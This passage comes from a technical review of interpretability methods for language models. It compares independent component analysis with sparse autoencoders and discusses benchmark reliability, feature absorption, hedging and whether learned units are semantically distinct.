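Guessing is right 20% of the time. If the annotators recognised a theme on some sides and guessed on the rest, their results imply that they recognised about 27% of ICA sides and 14% of the original ones. Most components seem to have a meaning on only one side, so 27% of sides corresponds to roughly 54% of components. This is weaker than Musil and Mareček's claim that most components represent semantic features, though the test may miss some themes.

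The language models' percentages are on a different scale. GPT-3.5 saw each group of words five times in different orders and had to find the intruder at least three times. Independent random guesses would meet this standard 6% of the time.

Some components were surprisingly narrow, with separate ones for years, basketball scores, percentages and the surnames of famous people called David. Components could also be combined by multiplying a word's values on them. In embeddings trained on fiction, the product of the sound and animal components was highest for words such as *growl*, *barking* and *purr*.

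### ICA as a baseline for SAEs

Cunningham and colleagues compared ICA with SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They scored 150 units of each kind with the same type of automated test that Bai and Ma later used on CRATE's neurons. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each unit, and GPT-3.5 predicted the unit's activity from it. In the early layers, SAE units scored well above ICA components, PCA components, random directions and the original coordinates. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA components scored about as well as SAE units, and in the last layer SAE units scored only slightly above the alternatives.

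The comparison could be unfair because an SAE unit has a threshold, while an ICA component is positive on about half of a typical dataset. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also tested versions of ICA and PCA that kept only as many active components per token as the SAE did. The difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the gap.

They called ICA the best of the alternatives and suggested that this was because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. However, a unit's kurtosis correlated only weakly with its score, with the correlation reported as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.

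An earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, shows how much these scores depend on the choice of text. In layer 2, SAE units beat every baseline when the test used only strongly activating excerpts or only random ones, but they did no better than the original coordinates when the test mixed the two. A direction that stays high throughout a page of numbers can score well on the mixed test because an explanation such as "numeric values" separates that page from other text, even if it doesn't help predict which tokens on the page activate the direction most.

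### Fitting ICA to language models

Liu and Han argue that such comparisons underestimated ICA. They point out that the 2023 baseline used FastICA from the software library scikit-learn without optimising it, and they found that a standard implementation often fails to converge on language-model activations. Their method, ICA Lens, makes three changes:

1. It divides each activation by its length before whitening, which reduces the influence of a few extremely large activations.
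2. If some components are still moving when the iterations run out, it accepts the layer as long as 95% of them have settled. It flags the rest as unstable.
3. If a layer still fails, it halves the number of components and tries again.

Liu and Han tested the first two changes on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, with one million activations per layer. The table gives the number of layers accepted:

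| | All components must settle | 95% must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2 | 6 |
| Normalised activations | 8 | 10 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement from 2 to 10 layers. The last two layers passed only because the standard was lower.

Convergence is also weak evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 activations, the normalised fit met the strict standard in nine layers, one more than with a million, but 1,000 points in 768 dimensions are easy to overfit. After whitening, if a direction points at one typical activation, that activation alone adds about 590 to the average fourth power of the projections onto that direction, even if the data is Gaussian noise. With a million activations, it adds only about 0.6.

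The criticism of the 2023 baseline is plausible but untested. Cunningham and colleagues used about four million activations for ICA, so too little data was probably not the problem. Liu and Han did not refit ICA to Pythia-70M or repeat the automated scoring, so it is unclear whether a better fit would have changed the ranking.

### Kurtosis and context length

Liu and Han applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three, ICA components had higher excess kurtosis than the decoder directions of public SAEs. Since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, this result mainly confirms that the search worked. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because an SAE computes its feature activations with an encoder and a threshold, not by projecting onto its decoder directions.

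Components with high kurtosis tend to capture simple patterns. To measure how much text a component needs, Liu and Han took the tokens on which it scored highest, typically about 20. They then cut down the preceding text, looking for the shortest excerpt, up to 11 tokens, that kept the component among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Across the three models, the rank correlation between excerpt length and kurtosis ranged from −0.41 to −0.50.

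For example, a GPT-2 component for the word *after* needs only the word itself and has an excess kurtosis of 298. A component for video-game language needs about three tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 31. If these were on-off features, they would be active on 0.3% and 2.8% of tokens, by the earlier kurtosis formula. The relationship may therefore partly reflect rarity, since one particular word is usually rarer than a broad topic.

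Liu and Han suggest this explains why units with high kurtosis are easier to interpret, since a reader can see the trigger in a short excerpt. It also means kurtosis is a poor guide to which components matter most, because ranking by it would favour detectors for single words over those that track an argument or a repeated structure.

### Labelling 150 components

To find out how many components people can interpret, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, including its token embeddings. An annotator looked at the examples that activated a component most strongly and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar sentences that should not, and revised the label until it fitted the results. For the video-game component, a sentence advising when to fight a dragon scored 21.5, the highest of any component at that token, while a sentence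 with the same structure about leaving before dinner scored 0.2.

The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of those labels. Fifty-four components responded to particular words and 11 to surface form, such as a first letter. Others responded to phrases, sentence structure, topics or repetition of earlier text.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and rated each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported and six partially supported, and gave 112 of the 127 a rating of at least 8. Because the expert saw each original label before writing the sentences, the audit tests whether the labels are defensible but doesn't show whether two people would independently choose the same ones.

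Several features of the study could make these figures too high:

- Liu and Han call the annotators experts but do not identify them or say whether they were independent of the project.
- The sample contains only components that had converged.
- Annotators labelled only the side with the strongest example, so a component can count as interpretable even if its other side is not.
- Nobody labelled PCA components, random directions or SAE units under the same protocol.

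The last omission matters most, because people can often find a pattern in a handful of extreme examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random-feature baselines matched trained SAEs on several common tests, including automated interpretability. Without a similar baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 85% high-confidence rate is due to ICA.

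The published labels offer a partial check, since a component with almost no excess kurtosis is statistically similar to a random direction. Eight of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis below 1.2. The annotators called five of these unclear and gave the other three low-confidence labels, so they evidently did not find a convincing pattern in every component. But their software displayed each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their judgement.

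The labels of a word's active components also depend on the preceding text. Liu and Han examined a paragraph that uses *bank* twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In the token embeddings, all four uses have the same components. In later layers, the first financial *bank* activates components for finance and organisations, while *grassy bank* activates ones for water and places. The last *bank* refers to a river, but the words that make this clear come after it, and its components still include finance and investment.

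### Probing and perturbation

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark suite for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, selects the few units that best distinguish one class of text from others and trains a classifier on them. ICA performed about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA in all three models.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few units affects one concept but not others. It trains a classifier for each class, sets the $N$ units most associated with one class to zero, and subtracts the damage to the other classifiers from the damage to that class's classifier. ICA did better than SAEs at small and medium $N$, but SAEs matched or outperformed it at large $N$.

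Removing the same number $N$ takes away a larger share of the ICA code than of the SAE's units. ICA Lens counts the two sides of a component separately, so a layer of Gemma 2 2B has at most 4,608 ICA sides, compared with 16,384 units in the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs. Removing 500 therefore removes at least 11% of the ICA code but only 3% of the SAE's units. An SAE may also divide a concept among several units, so removing a few may leave much of it intact. ICA's advantage at small $N$ could come from having fewer and broader units rather than from separating concepts more cleanly.

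Chanin's audit raises a more basic doubt about the perturbation test. Running each test five times with different random seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE gave an estimate of how far apart two single-run scores must be to count as different:

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 units | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Newer probing test with 113 datasets, 1 unit | 0.763 | 0.004 |
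| Perturbation, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Perturbation, 500 units | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 units, the perturbation test is so noisy that it can barely distinguish an average SAE from one that scores zero. Liu and Han reduced this noise by averaging over layers and datasets, but averaging would not help if the test measures the wrong thing.

Chanin found that SAEs' perturbation scores fell during training on Gemma-2-2B activations whenever the test removed 50 or more units. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 units on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. With ten units removed, the rank correlation between the perturbation score and how well an SAE had learned the true directions was −0.03. With 500 removed, the correlation rose to 0.60, but it was 0.71 when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to represent. Chanin advises against using the test at all.

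Liu and Han cite the audit and treat their perturbation results as one diagnostic among several. But ICA's clearest advantage over SAEs is at small $N$, where the test is least reliable, so the scores are weak evidence for that advantage. The audit does not show that the advantage is false, because Chanin tested only SAEs.

Sparse probing was a more reliable measure. On the synthetic data, its scores with one and four units had rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.76, respectively, with how well the SAEs had learned the true directions. With 16 units, almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, even though their dictionaries varied widely in quality. Similar probing scores for ICA and SAEs therefore do not show that their units are equally good.

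The newer probing test was the most reliable that Chanin examined, and it uses as many datasets as the concept-detection test of BeFOND described earlier. If the same threshold applies to the BeFOND test, BeFOND's lead of 0.004 over BatchTopK at 16,384 units is at the limit of what the test can detect, and its lead of 0.016 at 524,288 units is well above that limit.

### Overlap with SAE directions

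Typical ICA components are much closer to an SAE direction than chance would explain, but few are close copies. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Depending on the model, the median similarity in the labelled sample was 0.42 to 0.44, the lowest was 0.08 to 0.10, and the highest was 0.68 to 0.75. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.08 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions.

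Liu and Han take the weak matches as a sign that ICA finds directions that SAEs miss, but some unmatched components may be noise. Of the three components with the least overlap, one from each model, two have low-confidence labels and an excess kurtosis of 1.0 or less. Three examples are too few to tell, but Liu and Han could test this by comparing overlap with label confidence across the whole sample.

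ICA components and SAE units also differ in how long they stay active within a sentence. In a sentence about visiting a bank, most of the strongest SAE units peaked at a single token or a short span, while one ICA component stayed active across *bank*, *deposit*, *check*, *withdraw* and *cash*. This could make ICA useful for following a topic and SAEs better for locating a specific event.

Comparing ICA components with SAE units can also expose bad labels. One Gemma SAE unit had a public label about encouragement, but the nearest ICA component responded to stories about women. The SAE unit scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 41 on a sentence about a man who likes cars. The ICA label therefore seems closer to what the SAE unit detects.

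### At most *d* components

Standard ICA finds at most one component per dimension, or 2,304 per layer in Gemma 2 2B, while the widest Gemma Scope SAEs have about a million units. Using both sides of each component at most doubles the number of concepts ICA can separate. If the model stores more features than that in superposition, some must share a component or have none. The labelling study cannot detect missing concepts because it tests only whether the existing components have a meaning, so ICA could get a perfect score and still miss most of what a layer represents.

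Liu and Han acknowledge this limit and recommend ICA as a first look at a model, before researchers decide where a large SAE is worth the compute. They fitted ICA to each layer using only one million activations, while Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. Their collection of fitted components on Hugging Face now also includes the larger Qwen 3.5 9B. The ICA Lens website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, has a tutorial for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model.

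### Independence remains untested

None of these experiments on language models tests whether the components are independent. Liu and Han measure each component's kurtosis separately. As shown earlier, making white units more non-Gaussian lowers their total correlation, but the lowest total correlation ICA can reach may still be large.

The *bank* example suggests that the components are still dependent. At the first use of *bank* in its financial sense, GPT-2's strongest components in one layer include one for finance and another for currencies, two topics that often occur together. One token can't show that this holds across the corpus, but the pattern resembles the dependence that Oyama and colleagues found between related components of word embeddings. Their measure of dependence would be easy to compute for the fits that Liu and Han have released.

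## Why independent units may or may not be semantically distinct

Many ICA components and SAE units have a recognisable meaning, but that does not show that independence gave them one. The argument that independence should lead to distinct meanings has four premises:

1. The network stores concepts as separate parts that add up to the activation.
2. These parts vary independently over the data.
3. The objective finds the parts.
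4. The parts it finds match concepts that people use.

The uniqueness theorems address whether the objective finds the parts. The other three premises can fail even when an objective works perfectly.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts may not have a direction of their own. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, which takes up two dimensions of activation space, and the months around another circle. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Their examples are the latitude and longitude of a place, which might be independent, and dog breeds, which exclude one another.

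The circle of days is not reducible in this sense. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around the circle. The two coordinates are then uncorrelated however the axes are rotated, so a decorrelation penalty is always zero. But their mutual information is at least 1.95 bits at every rotation, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day. ICA would still return two components, neither of which would correspond to a concept.

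An SAE can instead give each day its own unit. These seven units have clear meanings, but they are dependent because only one is active at a time. On tokens that name a day, their total correlation is 1.33 bits. The order of the days remains only in the angles between the dictionary directions. Interventions by Engels and colleagues indicate that this order matters, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to do arithmetic with days, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

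### Dogs and animals

Even concepts with their own directions are often dependent, because one implies another. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a dog, and every dog counts as an animal. The covariance of the two features is $0.02 - 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.018$. Their standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.14, so the correlation is 0.43. The mutual information is

$$H(0.02) - 0.1\,H(0.2) = 0.141 - 0.072 = 0.069 \text{ bits}$$

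There are only three possible cases (no animal, a dog, or another animal), and three pairs of on/off units can distinguish them:

| Units | Correlation | Mutual information | Average active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | 0.43 | 0.069 bits | 0.12 |
| "dog" and "animal but not dog" | −0.04 | 0.002 bits | 0.10 |
| "animal" and "animal but not dog" | 0.88 | 0.330 bits | 0.18 |

All three pairs carry the same information, so an independence objective selects the second, although most people would choose the first. The squared-correlation penalty in Oursland's loss is 0.37 for "animal" and "dog" but 0.004 for the second pair.

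Reconstruction does not rule out the second pair, because a linear decoder works with it, although one failed with Barlow's independent code. If the concepts have directions $v_A$ and $v_D$, the decoder can assign $v_A + v_D$ to the "dog" unit and $v_A$ to the other unit. The second pair is also the sparsest of the three, so a sparsity penalty favours it too.

FastICA cannot return both "animal" and "dog", because its units must be exactly uncorrelated. If it keeps "dog", the best replacement for "animal" is a unit with a value of 1 for other animals and 0.08 for dogs.

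Concepts that exclude each other can also be strongly dependent if they are common. If 60% of tokens are English text and the rest are computer code, a unit for English and a unit for code have a mutual information of 0.97 bits. A single unit carries the same information without this dependence, so an independence objective does not favor keeping both.

If two concepts always occur together with the same strength, the data contains only the sum of their directions, and no statistic can show how to divide that sum. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that separating such concepts requires further assumptions, but that even a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough in principle.

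### Independent units with little meaning

Independence alone does not give a unit a meaning. Suppose a vocabulary has 65,536 equally common tokens, numbered in random order. The 16 binary digits of a token's number are exactly independent, and together they identify the token. But each digit only splits the vocabulary into two arbitrary halves. A network is unlikely to store tokens this way, so this example mainly shows that independence is not enough without the other premises.

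A more realistic case is a word's first letter, which says little about a text's topic, so a unit for "starts with S" could be almost independent of topic units. This unit counts as semantically distinct because it responds to one concept that a person can state, but it carries almost no information about the word's meaning. Liu and Han labelled some ICA components of this kind.

### Feature absorption

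First letters are also the main test case for a common fault in SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a unit in a Gemma Scope SAE that responds to tokens starting with S. The unit detected these tokens with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stayed off for the token "short", and a unit for the word "short" came on instead.

They then tested which unit supplied the first letter. The "short" unit's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a supervised classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main unit's similarity. But the "short" unit was about five times as active on this token, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

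Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific unit has absorbed part of the general one. They reproduced it using four synthetic features with perpendicular directions. When the features were independent, an SAE with four units recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE learned one unit for the parent without the child and another whose output contained both directions. The other two features were unaffected.

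This is the same code as "dog" and "animal but not dog". An ordinary SAE has no independence term, so the sparsity penalty and the hierarchy together cause the absorption. Adding an independence penalty would probably make it worse. Adding units probably would too, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases in which the main unit is completely off and one other unit dominates.

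Absorption can lower the loss even when the hierarchy isn't strict. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, each concept has strength 1, and the L1 weight is 0.1. The absorbed code has a lower loss than the correct one as long as "animal" is absent from less than about 11% of the tokens where "dog" occurs.

### Feature hedging

Width causes a different problem when an SAE has too few units. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single unit on data with two features. The result is easy to predict for a unit that is on exactly when the first feature is present. The best bias is the average activation when the unit is off, and the best dictionary direction is the difference between the averages with the unit on and off:

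$$v_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\,v_2$$

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the unit represents only the first feature. The bias then includes the second feature at its average strength, which was 0.2 in the experiment, as the formula predicts. If the second feature is present on 20% of the inputs with the first and never otherwise, as when the first is "animal" and the second is "dog", the bracket is 0.2. Allowing the unit's value to vary raises the predicted share of the second feature to 0.24, and the share in the trained SAE's unit was about a quarter. When the features tended not to occur together, the unit included a negative component of the second one.

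Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". It occurs only when the features are dependent and the SAE has too few units, and it is caused by the reconstruction error. A stronger L1 penalty prevented it for two positively correlated features, but not for hierarchical or negatively correlated ones. With two units, the SAE learned the correlated features correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

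One experiment measured hedging on activations from Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 units to a trained SAE, continuing the training, and checking how far the old dictionary directions moved along the new ones. A control SAE received the same extra training without new units. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but some remained at the largest width tested, 65,536 units. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging, but it also increases absorption.

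### The wrong number of active units

Correlated features can also mix when each has its own unit but too few units are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), five features with perpendicular directions were each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active units learned all five exactly. With an average of 1.8, it mixed that one feature into the units for the other four, even though training started from the correct solution.

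A larger test used 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. An SAE limited to five active units had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Training to reduce reconstruction error therefore favors mixing features over learning the true ones at this limit. SAEs with 18 active units also mixed features, but many of their units were still correct. With 11 active units, the SAE recovered every feature.

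In this case, features mix because the sparsity limit is too strict, and the dependence between features determines which ones mix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active units. They base this on the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions, which they can compute without knowing the true features. In their synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the correct sparsity setting. For Gemma-2-2B, the setting they selected also gave the best results for classifiers that used only a few units.

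### No canonical set of units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller parts).

Inserting units from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller SAE is complete. In an experiment on GPT-2, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 units had no close match among the smaller SAE's 768. Adding such unmatched units generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had missed information.

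"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether units are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 units. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. The direction for Albert Einstein divided into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right unit from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so a large part of what distinguishes the original units may not divide in this way.

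"Einstein" is also a good concept, and a unit for it can be semantically distinct without being atomic. People have concepts at many levels of detail, such as "Einstein" and "scientist", and choose between them according to the task, so the fourth premise is ambiguous. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing an SAE's width to suit the purpose.

Sparsity and enough width together cause such combined units, even if the parts are completely independent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes, the example used earlier to compare additive codes with mixtures. A wide SAE can learn a unit for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that each coloured shape activates one unit instead of two.

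An independence objective would not prevent this. If all nine combinations are equally common, the six separate units have a total correlation of 2.34 bits, because the colours exclude one another and so do the shapes. The nine combined units have a total correlation of only 1.36 bits, so the separate units look more dependent even though colour and shape are independent.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE jointly with a meta-SAE and penalizes units that can be decomposed. On GPT-2 Large, its units occurred together less often than those of an ordinary SAE and had higher automated interpretability scores. The lower co-occurrence is weak evidence that the units are more atomic, since absorption also reduces co-occurrence. The interpretability scores are better evidence, but as the paper acknowledges, narrower units can also score higher.

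### A benchmark with known features

These experiments on language models cannot show which units are wrong, because nobody knows the models' true features. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created synthetic activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has its own direction and each activation is a sum of features, so the first premise holds by construction. The second premise fails because the features are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which features with the same parent exclude one another.

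In the standard test, which uses SAEs with 4,096 units, the best type of SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88 when each unit was used as a detector for its closest feature. Supervised classifiers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, which shows that the activations contain the information needed to detect them. The two scores cover somewhat different sets of features, so the gap between them is only approximate.

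Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are linear. Their evidence is convincing for the synthetic data, but it cannot show that language models satisfy this assumption. The benchmark also combines several causes of failure. The SAEs have only a quarter as many units as there are features, so feature hedging is expected, and the feature directions overlap. Apart from the hierarchy, dependence between features seems to matter little, because strengthening the correlations lowered F1 only slightly.

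Matching-pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. With fewer dimensions, they explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the SAEs' more flexible encoder, which can use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

### Separating dependent concepts

Distinct concepts can still be found when they are correlated. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with enough units and the right sparsity exactly recovered 50 correlated features, although the test was favourable because the features had perpendicular directions. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues does not assume independence either, but a strict hierarchy violates one of its conditions, as noted earlier.

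Weak dependence may also do little harm in practice. Suppose two rare topics each appear on 0.1% of tokens and occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. Their correlation is only 0.009, so a penalty on squared correlation would have little effect on the units.

Mueller and colleagues tested stronger correlations using about 382,000 sentences they generated with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They made pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. Supervised classifiers and one type of SAE identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5. An SAE trained on the differences between pairs of sentences remained stable when the correlation was complete, but the pairs gave it extra information about which concepts had changed. The concepts did not form a hierarchy, so the result does not show that "dog"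 and "animal" would be equally easy to separate at a correlation of 0.43.

### Models that allow dependence within groups

Another response is to require independence only where it is plausible. Independent subspace analysis, an extension of ICA, divides the sources into groups and allows any dependence within a group. It minimises the total correlation between groups:

$$\sum_{k} H(s_k) - H(s_1, \dots, s_K)$$

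where each $s_k$ is now a vector of sources. With one group for colour and one for shape, this is $1.585 + 1.585 - 3.170 = 0$ bits, so the correct grouping is optimal. The two coordinates of the circle of days can also form a group. The drawback is that the objective doesn't determine the axes within a group, so someone still has to find out what varies there.

Engels and colleagues make a similar proposal for language models. They suppose that an activation is the sum of many sparse features, each of which may have several dimensions, and that the features are independent of each other but the dimensions within a feature need not be. They found the circles by clustering an SAE's dictionary directions by cosine similarity to get candidate features, then examining the activations reconstructed from each cluster. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025),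 each unit is instead a product of two linear functions of the activation, so a few units together can describe a curved shape. One group of units describes a circle for the first digits of years.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed for hierarchies. They add up the losses of several nested SAEs, the smallest of which uses only the first few units:

$$L = \sum_{m} \beta_m\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R_m\big)$$

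Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ units, $R_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and the weights $\beta_m$ are all 1 in the standard version. Suppose the smallest SAE has a unit for "animal" but none for "dog". If that unit stays off for dogs, the squared error on those inputs rises from 1 to 2, so the loss discourages absorption.

But the smallest SAE is also narrow, so it hedges. By the same calculation as before, its best "animal" unit includes about a fifth to a quarter of the dog direction. Absorption adds a negative component of "dog" to the encoder of the "animal" unit, while hedging adds a positive one. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues chose the weights so that the two effects roughly cancelled. With one parent and three child features, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller SAE gave almost perfect units. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight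 of the next larger one improved several scores, although one of them came from the perturbation test that Chanin's later audit advises against.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best feature recovery on SynthSAEBench, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. Their advantage came from the assumption that some concepts are more general than others, which is more realistic for this data than independence.

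Matching pursuit allows a different kind of dependence, overlap between dictionary directions. Costa and colleagues point out that matching pursuit can find the right units even when this overlap is strong, provided that the overlap stays within small groups of directions. On handwritten digits, it first chose units that resembled whole digits, then units that added pen strokes. Its poor results on SynthSAEBench suggest that a method that can represent a hierarchy won't necessarily learn the right one.

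### Testing units by intervention

Corpus statistics describe only the combinations that occur in the data. If every dog is an animal, no text contains "dog" without "animal", so one cannot tell from the data whether the network handles the two separately. A researcher can create the missing combination by adding only the dog direction to an activation, then check whether the output changes in ways specific to dogs. Intervention similarly revealed, in the experiment on "short", that a unit which appeared to represent one word also supplied its first letter.

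Units that are statistically selective may not be selective in their effects. Mueller and colleagues found that most SAE units predicted only one of the four concepts they studied, but each concept was spread over many units, typically about ten. When they changed the unit most associated with a concept, the output often changed in other concepts too. Yet changing one unit rarely altered the effect of changing another. Two units can therefore act separately while each affects several concepts.

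Overlapping directions are one source of such side effects. If another part of the network reads feature $k$ by projecting the activation onto its direction $w_k$, adding $\delta$ times the direction $w_j$ changes that reading by $\delta\, w_j^\top w_k$. The squared changes to all the other readings add up to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \big(w_j^\top w_k\big)^2$$

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use this sum to bound the side effects of an intervention. The sum cannot be zero in an overcomplete dictionary because of the lower limit on overlaps given earlier. But if the overlap is spread evenly over 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, each reading changes by about $0.02\,\delta$. A nonlinear reader with a threshold can filter out changes that small.

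Miller and colleagues added a penalty to an SAE to reduce the overlaps, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the SAE inserted in its middle. While the model solved maths problems, they replaced units for first names with other units. When they replaced the unit for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the correct answer. Stronger penalties made such interventions more selective without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard maths test. Because fine-tuning changed the model, these results show that researchers can make units easier to control separately, but not that the original model stored them separately.

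Miller and colleagues base their approach on a different kind of independence, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It requires that changing one mechanism leave the others unchanged, but it allows the variables to be dependent. "Dog" and "animal" can satisfy it even though they are correlated in text.

We also have to allow for relations between meanings when we interpret interventions. Strengthening a "dog" unit should also make the model write about an animal, so that side effect is not a fault. Strengthening an "animal" unit is more informative. If it makes the model write about dogs more than about cats or horses, the unit probably contains part of the dog direction, as hedging predicts. But a large change can also push an activation far outside its normal range, where the output may reveal little about how the network works on real text.
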